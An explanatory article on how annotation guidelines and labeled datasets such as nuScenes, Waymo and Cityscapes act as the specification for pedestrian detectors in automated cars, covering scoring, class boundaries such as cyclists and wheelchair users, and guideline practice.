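# Annotation guidelines and labeled datasets as the specification of learned perception

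## Why a perception network lacks a written specification

An object detector is a program that lists the objects in an image. Automated cars use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and other road users in their camera images, and the planning and braking software acts on the result. Most modern detectors are neural networks, so no programmer writes the rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post. Engineers collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the network until its output resembles the marks.

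Annotators do the marking, and their annotation guideline is the set of written and illustrated instructions on what to mark and how. A label is what an annotator records about an object or image, typically a class name and a rectangular box. Engineers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they train or score a network against, whether or not those labels are correct.

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must achieve under stated conditions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives an invented example in which the network must recognize 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night, both in fine weather. A specification describes the behavior a component must show, so that someone can judge the component against it. Engineers can write one for a brake controller before they build it. They have no such document for the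 central task of a pedestrian detector, and the annotation guideline and the labels serve as a substitute.

### How a detector works and how engineers score it

In *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning*, Tan, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a fairly ordinary detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. Each image has 1600 by 900 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. That makes 4.32 million numbers, which the team scaled down before feeding them to the network. For each object, the network returns a box's center, width and height, a class, and a confidence value. The team randomly split 849 scenes into 594 for training and 255 for checking the result.

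Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The network computes boxes and classes for a batch of training images. A formula called the loss expresses the difference between that output and the labels as a single number, and an algorithm then shifts each of the network's parameters (about 7 million here) slightly in the direction that lowers the number. The engineers' definition of "pedestrian" can affect this calculation only through the labels.

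For scoring, engineers run the trained network on the held-out images and compare its boxes with the labels there. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes A and B is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose an annotator drew a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a woman at a crossing, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. If the scoring rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the output counts as a correct detection. If it requires 0.7, the same output counts as both a miss and a false alarm, because both boxes are left unmatched.

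Recall is the share of labeled objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. If it finds 180 of 200 labeled pedestrians, recall is 0.9 and the miss rate is 0.1. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because it can be high even when a program finds nothing. One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) gave an example from a different task. If 10% of the entries in a dataset are faulty, a program that always answers "no fault" is 90% accurate but finds none of the faults.

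Recall divides by the number of labeled people, which can be smaller than the number of people present. If the annotator overlooked a man half hidden by a parked van, the detector's recall doesn't drop when it misses him, and detecting him counts as a false alarm.

### No known condition on pixels

A rule for recognizing pedestrians from pixel values is hard to write. It would have to accept a picture of a man in a dark coat at dusk and one of the same man in a yellow raincoat at noon, though the two may share hardly any pixel values. It would also have to reject a life-size figure on a bus advertisement, whose pixels can closely match those of a real person. Describing a pedestrian by parts, such as a head above a torso above two legs, only postpones the problem, because "head" and "leg" must also be defined in terms of pixels, and a person standing behind a hedge has no visible legs.

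Engineers in the car industry faced this problem before neural networks became the dominant method. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), examined how camera and radar functions fit ISO 26262, the then newly published safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Under that standard, developers refine safety goals step by step into technical specifications and verify each step against the one above. Anti-lock brakes and stability control suit this process because physical models of the vehicle are complete enough to yield complete specifications. Object recognition does not, because nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. Developers instead pick out some distinguishing factors, collect classified samples, and generalize from those, which produces a model that Spanfelner and colleagues call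 "underspecified". They conclude that the samples are only a partial specification, since even thousands of hours of classified driving video cover a very small part of all possible situations and the right answer for the remaining inputs is still undefined.

Spanfelner and colleagues compare a perception network with an airbag whose designers had equated "accident" with acceleration above a certain threshold. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired and caused a crash, and the case went to Germany's Federal Court. The specification was wrong, but because it existed, an engineer could have asked about potholes before anyone built the device. With an underspecified model, they argue, nobody can judge the effect of the gaps in advance, even in theory, because the model's generalization forms only during development. Testing a network's neurons individually can show that each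 one works, but it gives little evidence about whether the car will brake for the right things.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up the argument by asking what the specification is for recognizing a pedestrian. They suggest that the task may be inherently unspecifiable, and point to evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, engineers can require that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall and discard any detection that breaks the rule. This rule excludes some false detections but isn't enough to identify a pedestrian. It also applies to a person's estimated height in the world, which the system must first compute from pixels.

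None of this proves that a definition is impossible. In one sense, every trained detector contains a formula for "pedestrian", since the network is itself a condition on pixels, with millions of parameters. But engineers cannot use that formula to specify the same network, because every output would then be correct by definition.

Researchers who prove programs correct have encountered the same gap. A proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to verify. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what that property would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they think writing it may be impossible for some tasks. They suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. This helps because distance has a unit and the property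 doesn't mention the network. But anyone testing the detector still needs to know where the objects are to check the distance. A simulator can supply their positions because its programmers placed them there, but for recordings from real roads the positions often come from annotators again.

### A network whose inputs have units

It is possible to write down properties that a neural network must satisfy. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (ρ, in feet), the angle to it (θ) and its relative heading (ψ), both in radians, and the speeds of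 the two aircraft (v_own and v_int, in feet per second). The network returns a score for each piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verification program of that name, lists ten properties for these networks. One of them concerns another aircraft straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

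The program searched for a combination of inputs that would break the rule. After about eight hours of computing, it had found none in the 42 networks to which the property applies. This result covers all of the infinitely many points in the region, which testing could not do, but it is not a strict guarantee because the program used rounded arithmetic.

A written property can still be wrong. Another property on the list required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers traced the failures to a strong bias toward repeating the previous advice and afterwards judged the behavior acceptable. They still knew exactly which property had failed and for which inputs.

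The corresponding property of a pedestrian detector would look like this:

for every image x and every box b, if Ped(x, b), then the detector returns a "pedestrian" box b′ with IoU(b, b′) ≥ 0.5.

Suppose a specification has the form "if Ped(x, b), then ...", where Ped(x, b) means that box b in image x encloses a pedestrian. A computer can check everything after "then", but there is no formula for Ped(x, b). Engineers have only a finite list of images and boxes for which annotators answered yes. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, avoids this problem because its network's inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. Other equipment has to detect the other aircraft first.

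Much of what surrounds the word "pedestrian" in a requirement can be stated in physical units. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts with the requirement that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives more detailed requirements from it. When the car is 50 meters away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or within one meter of the crossing, place them within 50 centimeters of their true position, and miss none of them in more than one of five frames. The 50 meters come from a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that sheds about 20 km/h each second. A reader can check that distance, and it looks generous, since steady braking at this rate takes three seconds and about 25 meters, while 50 meters is what the car would cover in three seconds without slowing. No comparable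 check exists for "pedestrian", because the requirements use the word without defining it, even when they demand that all pedestrians in the data be correctly labeled, which leaves the annotators to decide what it means.

### From the concept to the behavior

The route by which a concept reaches the network has several links:

intended concept → guideline → annotator → label → training loss and score → learned behavior

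Meaning can be lost at each step, starting with the guideline, where someone has to turn a purpose such as "do not hit people" into instructions about boxes. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for automated driving, describes the standards, criteria and instructions that guide annotators as still poorly defined. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) lists unclear class definitions, edge cases and unclear purposes among the problems. Unclear purposes may be the worst of these, because an annotator who does not know whether the labels are for emergency braking or for counting passers-by has no basis for deciding cases the guideline does not cover.

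Annotators misread instructions, tire, or overlook things, and *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* reports omitted attributes and errors in bounding boxes as recurring faults. The label format also loses information, because a class name and four coordinates can't record an annotator's uncertainty, such as "probably a person, perhaps a statue".

Engineers often change the labels again before training. Tan and colleagues merged the 23 classes of nuScenes into a few coarse ones, such as pedestrian, vehicle and animal. They also converted the dataset's three-dimensional boxes into flat ones by projecting the corners onto the image and taking the outermost coordinates. A box made this way usually fits a person more loosely than one drawn around their outline. They started from a network that other people had trained on COCO, a general image dataset with 80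 classes, so labels made for another purpose had already shaped the parameters.

The loss function introduces a further gap because, as Tan and colleagues point out, common loss functions penalize a wrong class without regard to what the error would lead to on the road. They tried to fix this by simulating the drive that would follow from the detector's output and adding a penalty for broken safety rules. To judge the simulated drives, they needed the true state of the road, which they took from the annotations.

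Even perfect labels would not fully determine what a network learns. A training set is necessarily incomplete, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) warns that a network can learn incidental details of the set. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same data may produce different networks. Two detectors can therefore agree on every labeled image but disagree on images from a new street, and the labels don't determine which detector is right.

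The test score exposes only some of these losses. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that engineers commonly split one dataset into training and test parts, so the two resemble each other, but their relation to what the car will meet in operation remains unknown. Annotators also label both parts under the same guideline. If that guideline led them to leave out people in wheelchairs, a network that learned to ignore such people could still reach a recall of 1.0 on the test images.

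## What an annotation guideline contains and how it fixes meaning

nuScenes, the collection of driving scenes on which Tan and colleagues trained their detector, is one of the few driving datasets whose annotation guideline outsiders can read. The self-driving taxi company nuTonomy, now called Motional, recorded the scenes in Boston and Singapore, and annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects. For a companion dataset, nuImages, annotators marked objects in 93,000 separate camera images. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe how both datasets came about and report that they share one system of classes.

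### The parts of the nuScenes guideline

Annotators choose from a fixed list of classes. Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, count 18 in the guideline, among them car, truck, trailer, bicycle, adult, child, police officer, construction worker, stroller, traffic cone and debris. The dataset's 23 classes also include animals and bicycle racks. Each object gets one class, so the other classes on the list narrow what each class name means. A road worker is an adult in ordinary English, but labeling him "adult" is a mistake because "construction worker" is also on the list.

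A short text and a few photographs describe each class. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of the wording that the nuImages annotators received. This wording defines a truck as a vehicle designed primarily to haul cargo, including pickups, lorries and the tractor units of articulated trucks. It defines a bicycle as a two-wheeled vehicle with human or electric power, designed for lower speeds on roads, sidewalks or bicycle paths. Ma and colleagues point out that the guideline contains no example of a finished three-dimensional box, although annotators have to draw such boxes around the points recorded by lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Annotators must work out how to draw the boxes from what they know about the size and shape of objects.

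Geometry rules determine where the box goes. Each nuScenes box has a position, width, length, height and heading. A heading requires a front, but some objects don't have one. A traffic cone looks the same from every direction, so its front has to be stipulated. According to Fong and colleagues, the front of a vehicle is one of its two shorter sides, and the front of a barrier or traffic cone is the side facing the main road the recording car is driving on.

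The catalogue Dataset Ninja describes attributes in nuImages as properties of an object that can change while its class stays the same. A vehicle is labeled as moving, stopped or parked, and a cycle as having a rider or not. The catalogue counts about 36,000 cycles outside the test images, and 22.4% of them have a rider.

Guidelines contain exceptions to their normal rules. Ma and colleagues report that annotators must mark a crowd of bicycles as a group, so a detector that finds each bicycle separately produces a series of false alarms. The nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining objects are invisible to the cameras, so a detector that uses only cameras is penalized for missing them.

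A guideline also needs rules for cases where the labeler is unsure. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) provides a good example from outside perception. Its labelers answered questions about research papers, and the published instructions let them answer "unsure" to any question. The instructions also included a request to flag complicated cases for discussion and a warning that some cases may force the team to redefine the instructions. A perception team needs a separate way to flag doubtful images, since the label itself can't record doubt.

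The team can check some of these rules with a program and others only by eye. At nuScenes, staff inspected every object's track through its scene, rendered videos to find missing boxes, and looked at every unusually sized object. They then checked that each object had a complete set of attributes that fitted its class, and required its class and size to stay constant throughout a scene. Unless the annotator starts a new track, this size rule conflicts with the bicycle rule whenever a cyclist dismounts, because the box should then shrink.

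### The bicycle that includes its rider

Under the instructions that follow the description of a bicycle, the annotator includes any rider in the box but leaves out a pedestrian standing next to the bicycle.

In ordinary English, a cyclist is not part of a bicycle. Madan and colleagues show a detector trained on images and text from the web that follows this usage and draws its box around the bicycle alone. The annotation instructions they reproduce include the rider in the box but give no reason. Ma and colleagues attribute this rule to driving safety, which is plausible because the rider and bicycle move together, and a single box gives the planning software the whole space the car must avoid.

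The difference can change a detector's score. Suppose a bicycle is 1 meter high and the top of its rider's head is 1.75 meters above the road. If the detector's box covers only the bicycle, and the labeled box includes the rider and is equally wide, their IoU is 1 / 1.75, or about 0.57. The detection passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.7, even though its box fits the bicycle exactly.

The rule also takes cyclists out of the recall figure for pedestrians, if annotators record them only inside bicycle boxes.

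Another project can reasonably define its classes differently. The worked example in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* uses the classes "pedestrian", a live person on foot, and "rider", a person on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard. A woman cycling is labeled as a bicycle with the attribute "with rider" in one scheme and as a rider in the other. Merging the two datasets by class name would train a network on contradictory labels for cyclists, even if every annotator had followed instructions perfectly.

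### Conditions, examples and exclusions

The truck entry relies mainly on one condition, that the vehicle was designed primarily to haul cargo. Annotators can apply this condition to models they have never seen. But a photograph doesn't show what a vehicle was designed for, so annotators infer it from the vehicle's shape, and they will probably mislabel a delivery van converted into a camper.

Stating conditions for membership hardly helps with debris, which Madan and colleagues call a catchall that is difficult to define in words. They suggest combining phrases such as "trash can" and "tree branch" with pictures. Examples quickly show what a typical member looks like, but not where the class ends. An annotator who has seen a trash can and a branch must still decide whether a flattened cardboard box counts as debris. Knowing that the labels are for a car that must not run over obstacles might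 settle the question when resemblance to the examples doesn't.

Exclusions settle individual boundary cases. For example, the trailer behind a tractor unit gets its own label, and a pedestrian beside a bicycle is left out of the bicycle's box. *Annotation Instructions*, from the annotation company Kognic, describes an instruction as a specification of what the customer wants annotated. Its example of a detailed rule is that the box around a car should not include the side mirrors. Two people checking such a rule will nearly always agree, but it makes the boxes narrower than the cars, which is a problem for software that plans a path between parked cars. An exclusion also covers only a case that somebody foresaw, so guidelines tend to grow.

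### Definition or designation

In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson discuss how the words in a requirement connect to the world, a question requirements engineers were asking long before anyone trained pedestrian detectors on large datasets. A definition, in their sense, introduces a new term using terms that already have a meaning. The chain of definitions must end in basic terms, and each of these gets its meaning from what Jackson calls a "designation", an informal rule by which people recognize instances of the term in the world.

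"x is a live person on foot" could serve as a designation of "pedestrian". An engineer can define a cyclist as a person who is riding a bicycle, given designations of "person", "bicycle" and "is riding". Applying this definition to a particular case depends entirely on people's ability to recognize persons, bicycles and riding.

Parts of the nuScenes guideline are definitions by this test. It defines the box of a ridden bicycle as the box around the bicycle and rider together, which is clear to anyone who can identify both. It also defines the front of a traffic cone, which is useful because no one could determine it by looking at cones.

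Most class descriptions look more like designations than definitions. Annotators who already know what a truck is can use "Vehicle designed primarily to haul cargo" to recall which trucks to include, and the photographs serve the same purpose. The description doesn't reduce trucks to anything more basic that a program could test.

The fit is imperfect because a designation concerns things in the world and an annotator sees only a recording. A man standing behind a bus is a pedestrian under any sensible designation, but nuScenes contains no box for him if no laser pulse or radar wave reached him. The label "pedestrian" in the dataset therefore means something like "a pedestrian whom the sensors registered and an annotator noticed". Designations should also be rules that people can apply reliably, whereas much of a guideline deals with cases where they can't.

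Other instructions, such as "flag this image", tell a worker what to do without giving any term a meaning. A guideline therefore contains designations, some definitions built on them, and a work procedure, and it helps to know which of these a given sentence belongs to. Suppose a car is required to pass a bicycle at a distance of at least 1.5 meters. An engineer who reads "bicycle" in the ordinary sense measures to the handlebar, while a tester using nuScenes labels measures to a box that also contains the rider's elbow. Both use the word correctly under their own designation, but they may disagree about whether the car met the requirement.

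### How companies arrive at their guidelines

*RE for AI in Practice*, by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, is based on 19 interviews with 20 participants between September 2024 and February 2025. The participants worked at six companies, including a car maker and several suppliers, and at four research organizations. The study cites Heyn and colleagues (2023), who found gaps in how the Swedish automotive sector specifies data. Its own interviews focus on the instructions given to annotators.

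According to the participants, safety specialists and perception engineers usually write the guideline, together with annotators and the client, and revise it as problems come up. Requirements engineers are rarely involved. One researcher at a supplier said the process is mostly ad hoc and evolves alongside data collection. A perception expert said that when the team decides it needs another property, it sends finished batches back to the annotators to add it.

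The study groups the difficulties into five challenges: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency between teams, and lack of money, time and staff. Edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. A data scientist explained that a guideline cannot be very concise and also cover every detail. Guidelines often exceed 140 pages, according to a 2020 evaluation of perception systems that the study cites. An annotator working to a quota won't consult 140 pages for each doubtful object, but a five-page guideline would leave her to decide most of them herself. A quality expert added that trying to define edge cases only uncovers more exceptions, such as construction workers, who may or may not count as pedestrians.

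People outside driving also complain about instructions. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), professional annotators named the instructions they receive as a main cause of delay and rework. Their view is useful support for the driving study, which relied largely on engineers and researchers, who might see annotation from the customer's side.

When a guideline changes, labels made under the old version stay as they were. Suppose annotators box only the bicycle under version 1.0 and include the rider under version 2.0. If the team keeps both sets of labels, "bicycle" has two meanings in one dataset, and training will push the network toward a compromise that satisfies neither version. Engineers can relabel the old images or train only on the new ones, provided they know which version was used for each image. *RE for AI in Practice* describes version-controlled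 guidelines as common practice, yet a head of research at a supplier reported that their team could not trace which annotation version had caused which problem, and that conflicting versions had destroyed 15% of the team's three-dimensional annotations.

These accounts explain well how guidelines go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do or what effects follow. The participants came from two European countries and the UK, and nobody checked their recollections of unsafe behavior or threefold rework costs against project records.

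### A template for annotation rules

Several of the same researchers then designed a remedy. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, published in December 2025, divides a guideline into two documents. The customer and the annotation company fill in a "negotiation card" before work begins. They then write each rule in a separate form that refers to the card.

The card has six fields: the objectives of the system and its model, the operating conditions and sampling plan, ethical and legal constraints, tools and classes, quality assurance, and control of the guideline itself. The worked example is an emergency braking system for city traffic. Under objectives, the card records that missing any road user within 50 meters is a safety failure, and that the software must distinguish pedestrians from riders because riders move faster. The sampling plan requires,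 among other things, that at least 10% of the data show wheelchair users and at least 5% show children. The customer inspects 100 of the 1,000 images delivered each week, and rejects a batch unless the annotators have found more than 99% of the road users.

If each image in that inspection shows five road users, the sample contains 500, and the threshold allows at most four misses. An annotation team that finds only 98.5% of road users would still pass about 13% of the time, assuming its misses are independent. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors overlook nobody, although they are people reading the same guideline as the annotators.

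Individual rules follow a fixed sentence pattern: when something occurs, in a certain context, the annotator shall perform an action, within a constraint. One pedestrian rule, written out in this form, reads:

*When a pedestrian is partly hidden, for instance from the waist down, in an urban environment, the annotator shall draw the box around the pedestrian's full estimated extent, including the estimated position of the feet on the ground.*

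The form requires a rationale, which here is that the software predicting the pedestrian's path needs the whole body and the point where it touches the ground. It also has fields for an identifier, a link to the card, a picture and a test of whether the annotator has complied. The template's sample test is an IoU of 0.95 with the ground truth, which would be very strict for this rule. If the person is 1.75 meters tall and the other three sides of the box are perfect, the annotator's guess at the hidden feet could differ by only about 9 centimeters from the reference, which would itself be someone's guess.

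DARS sorts rules into standard, edge-case and exception scenarios. Standard scenarios cover normal pedestrians and riders. An edge-case rule requires annotators to ignore a figure on a reflective surface if no corresponding person is there, because a network that learned to detect reflections would make the car brake for nothing. An exception rule requires them to flag any image of a person on foot on a highway or rural road, since the system is meant only for cities. The acceptance test for that rule is that no such images remain in the dataset. If a driver leaves the system on when entering a highway, the network will therefore have been trained without any labeled examples of people on foot there.

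A separate field covers control of the guideline. One person owns the card and the rules and must approve each change. Every batch of labels carries the version numbers of both documents, and all annotators must train again after a major revision. This would address the complaint about untraceable versions, as long as people record the numbers.

No one has yet shown that annotators label more accurately with DARS than without it. Its designers evaluated it using the worked example, which they adapted and simplified from a published safety case, and a list of 18 types of annotation error. They judged for themselves which causes of error each document addresses, counting 29 of 44 for the card and 18 for the rule template, and concluded that many errors begin with poor agreement between the parties. They acknowledge that these judgments may be biased. Their industrial partners gave positive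 but informal feedback, and they have yet to test DARS in working annotation projects.

The template doesn't remove the conflict between keeping guidelines concise and making them complete either. It makes each rule easier to find, test and change, but a rule with about nine fields is longer than a sentence in a manual, and there are just as many edge cases to cover.

### Guidelines that outsiders cannot read

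Ma and colleagues cite five lidar datasets for automated driving but found official annotation guidelines for only two, nuScenes and PandaSet. They write that the others published instructions to familiarize users with their competitions. In medical imaging, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* reports that 76% of recent competitions at MICCAI, a major conference in the field, did not disclose their labeling instructions. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) reviewed 74 social-computing papers that used machine learning. Of these, 43% reported giving annotators definitions or examples, and 47% contained too little information to tell. Annotators may have had instructions that a paper doesn't mention, but its readers then have only the labels to work from.

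An outsider who has only the labels cannot tell a mistake from a rule. If a dataset contains no box around a person in a shop window, the annotator may have overlooked a customer or correctly ignored a reflection. If boxes around bicycles vary in height, some annotators may have forgotten the rider, or the guideline may have changed halfway through. The outsider also cannot label new images the same way, which a company would need to do before testing a detector on its own streets.

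*Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023) proposes reconstructing missing instructions from the finished dataset by selecting representative images for each class and pairing them with short phrases. This method can recover what typical members of a class look like. It is much less likely to recover an exclusion, because excluded cases have no labels, and it cannot recover the reason for a rule.

A published guideline does not fully disclose how a dataset was labeled. Scale AI annotated nuScenes and ran several rounds of quality checks, but Fong and colleagues acknowledge that these checks remain undocumented. When a reviewer changed a box because they read a rule differently, the released dataset shows only the final box.

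## Deciding what belongs to a class

WordNet, a dictionary database, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which covers nearly everyone on a sidewalk. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, object that this definition leaves out people who use a wheelchair, roller-skate or ride a bike. Many annotators, however, work from guidelines that treat cyclists as a separate class. People who write guidelines have to decide such cases one at a time, and they decide them differently.

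### Eight hard cases in three guidelines

Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, publishes labeling rules with its dataset. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints them, and *InsightSeg* (2026) still uses them. In Cityscapes, a 2016 dataset recorded mostly in German cities, annotators outline objects instead of drawing boxes around them. They distinguish a "person" from a "rider" by whether the human would walk or use a device to move one meter. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset from the Paris region, has a very similar rule.

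The table shows how the guidelines for nuScenes, Waymo and Cityscapes treat eight cases. "Silent" means that no rule names the case.

| Case | nuScenes | Waymo | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | adult, plus a bicycle without a rider | pedestrian | person |
| Wheelchair user | wheelchair, with the user in the box | silent | rider |
| Child in a stroller | stroller, with the child in the box | the child gets a box, the stroller is left out | unclear |
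| Construction worker | construction worker | silent | silent |
| Person inside a car | silent | no label | part of the car |
| Mannequin | adult | no label | silent |
| Person on a poster | silent | no label | silent |
| Reflection of a person | label if clear (nuImages) | no label | silent |

Leaving out construction workers does little harm, because Waymo's annotators label everything they can recognize as a pedestrian, which includes a road worker on foot. Wheelchair users are a harder case. Waymo counts people on kick scooters, segways and skateboards as pedestrians and ends the list with "etc.", which suggests that wheelchair users also count but doesn't settle it. In Cityscapes, two rules conflict for the child in the stroller. If she moved one meter, she would not walk, which makes her a rider, but the definition of "person" explicitly includes toddlers.

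Engineers can merge or drop the annotators' classes when they score a detector. The *nuScenes* (2020) paper merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 labels. The *nuScenes* data card lists 9,161 boxes for construction workers and 503 for wheelchairs. Both are below the limit, but the benchmark counts construction workers as pedestrians and leaves wheelchairs out. A detector that misses every wheelchair user is therefore not penalized, while one that reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian may be marked down for a false positive.

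Counting wheelchair users as pedestrians would hardly have changed the score. The four classes that the benchmark merges into "pedestrian" have 220,194 boxes. If the 503 wheelchairs were added, a detector that missed all of them would lose about 0.2 percentage points of recall. *InfraParis* classes wheelchair users as riders, and its detection task, which has boxes only for the class "person", also excludes them.

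### Vagueness and open texture

In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann separated two reasons why people may be unsure whether a word applies. A word is vague if its use fluctuates even in familiar cases, as with "heap" or "pink". It has open texture if its use is settled for the cases people have met, but a new kind of case could still leave them unsure. In his example, chemical tests settle whether a piece of metal is gold, until a sample passes all of them and also emits a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought that more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list every way in which a future case might be strange.

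The border between "adult" and "child" in nuScenes is vague. A guideline could set an arbitrary cutoff at a height of 1.4 meters, and annotators would then disagree only about how tall someone is.

When rental e-scooters spread through cities in the late 2010s, they exposed the open texture of existing annotation classes, because a rider stands upright like a pedestrian but moves at the speed of a cyclist. Waymo's rules classify the rider as a pedestrian. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded from bicycles and e-scooters, has a separate "e-scooterist" class. It leaves out mopeds and large cargo cycles because few appeared in the recordings, so the next unfamiliar vehicle will again raise the question of which class it belongs to.

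The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar problem in "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958). In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that in the penumbra a judge cannot deduce the answer from the word and has to consider what the law should achieve. Annotators face the same difficulty with less time and usually without the authority to decide, and they often disagree about such cases.

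A guideline can at least tell annotators what to do when its rules don't determine an object's class. *InfraParis* tells annotators to mark an object "unlabeled" if they are uncertain and to write down every new type of object they encounter. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset in which annotators classify individual lidar points, has a fallback class for ambiguous objects and for objects whose class is missing from the list. The notes make the *InfraParis* procedure more useful, because a fallback label alone doesn't show whether the list lacks a class or the annotator couldn't see the object clearly.

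Even when a class is clearly defined, a photograph may not contain enough information to tell whether an object belongs to it. A dark shape at dusk, for example, could be a man or a statue. Waymo's annotators leave such a shape unlabeled, whereas the Caltech pedestrian dataset of 2009 has a separate label, "person?", for doubtful figures. CityPersons, a 2017 dataset that adds pedestrian boxes to Cityscapes images, marks posters and reflections as ignore regions, where the scoring rule counts neither misses nor detections.

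### A cyclist dismounts

A woman rides up to a crossing, stops, gets off and pushes her bicycle across. nuScenes has two labeled frames per second, so a dismount lasting a second and a half would produce about four labeled frames. The table shows the result of applying five sets of rules to these frames, including those of *D²-City* (2019), a collection of dashcam videos. "Open" means the rules don't settle how to label the frame.

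| Time | What the frame shows | Cityscapes | nuScenes | *MicroVision* | *D²-City* | *SemanticKITTI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | She is riding | rider and bicycle | bicycle with rider | cyclist | person and bicycle, linked | bicyclist |
| 0.5 s | She has stopped, one foot on the ground on each side | rider and bicycle | bicycle with rider | cyclist | person and bicycle, linked | bicyclist |
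| 1.0 s | Her right leg is above the saddle | open | open | open | person and bicycle, link open | bicyclist |
| 1.5 s | She is pushing the bicycle | person and bicycle | adult, and bicycle without rider | pedestrian and bicycle | person and bicycle, no link | bicyclist |

At 1.0 seconds, the label under the Cityscapes test depends on how she would move next, and therefore on whether she is getting on or off the bicycle. *MicroVision* counts someone mounting a bicycle as a cyclist but does not mention dismounting, which can look the same in a photograph. The annotator could look at the next frame to find out, but the training label would then depend on information that a detector receiving one image at a time does not have.

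This frame is easy to label under *SemanticKITTI*, which counts even a person standing close to a bicycle as a bicyclist because a single lidar scan has too few points to separate the rider from the vehicle. In *D²-City*, her class never changes because annotators always box the person and the cycle separately. They give both boxes the same group number while she is on the cycle, so the doubtful frame affects only the link between them.

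In nuScenes, the woman also has no recorded history from before the dismount, because she had no track of her own while riding. She first appears at 1.5 seconds, labeled as a new adult. The bicycle keeps its class but loses the attribute "with rider".

A break like this can be dangerous in a moving car. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The investigators did not trace the error to training labels.

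### What the word means and what the car must do

In his 1958 reply to Hart, the legal scholar Lon Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle, but excluding it would serve none of the usual purposes of a ban on vehicles. Fuller concluded that how a rule applies depends on its purpose, even in cases that seem plain.

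Guideline writers can decide whether someone counts as a pedestrian by the meaning of the word or by the purpose of the label. To decide by meaning, they ask whether competent speakers would call the person a pedestrian. Annotators already know the word, and the labels stay usable if the rest of the car changes. To decide by purpose, they ask whether the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, should treat the person as it treats pedestrians. This can settle cases on which speakers disagree, but it ties the labels to one planner.

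For a woman pushing a bicycle, both methods usually give the same answer. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 meters per second and moving bicycles average 4. If the planner predicts her position two seconds after she starts crossing a lane 3.5 meters wide, walking speed puts her 2.6 meters across, still in the lane, while cycling speed puts her 8 meters away, well past it. A planner that classifies her as a cyclist could therefore predict an empty lane while she is still in it.

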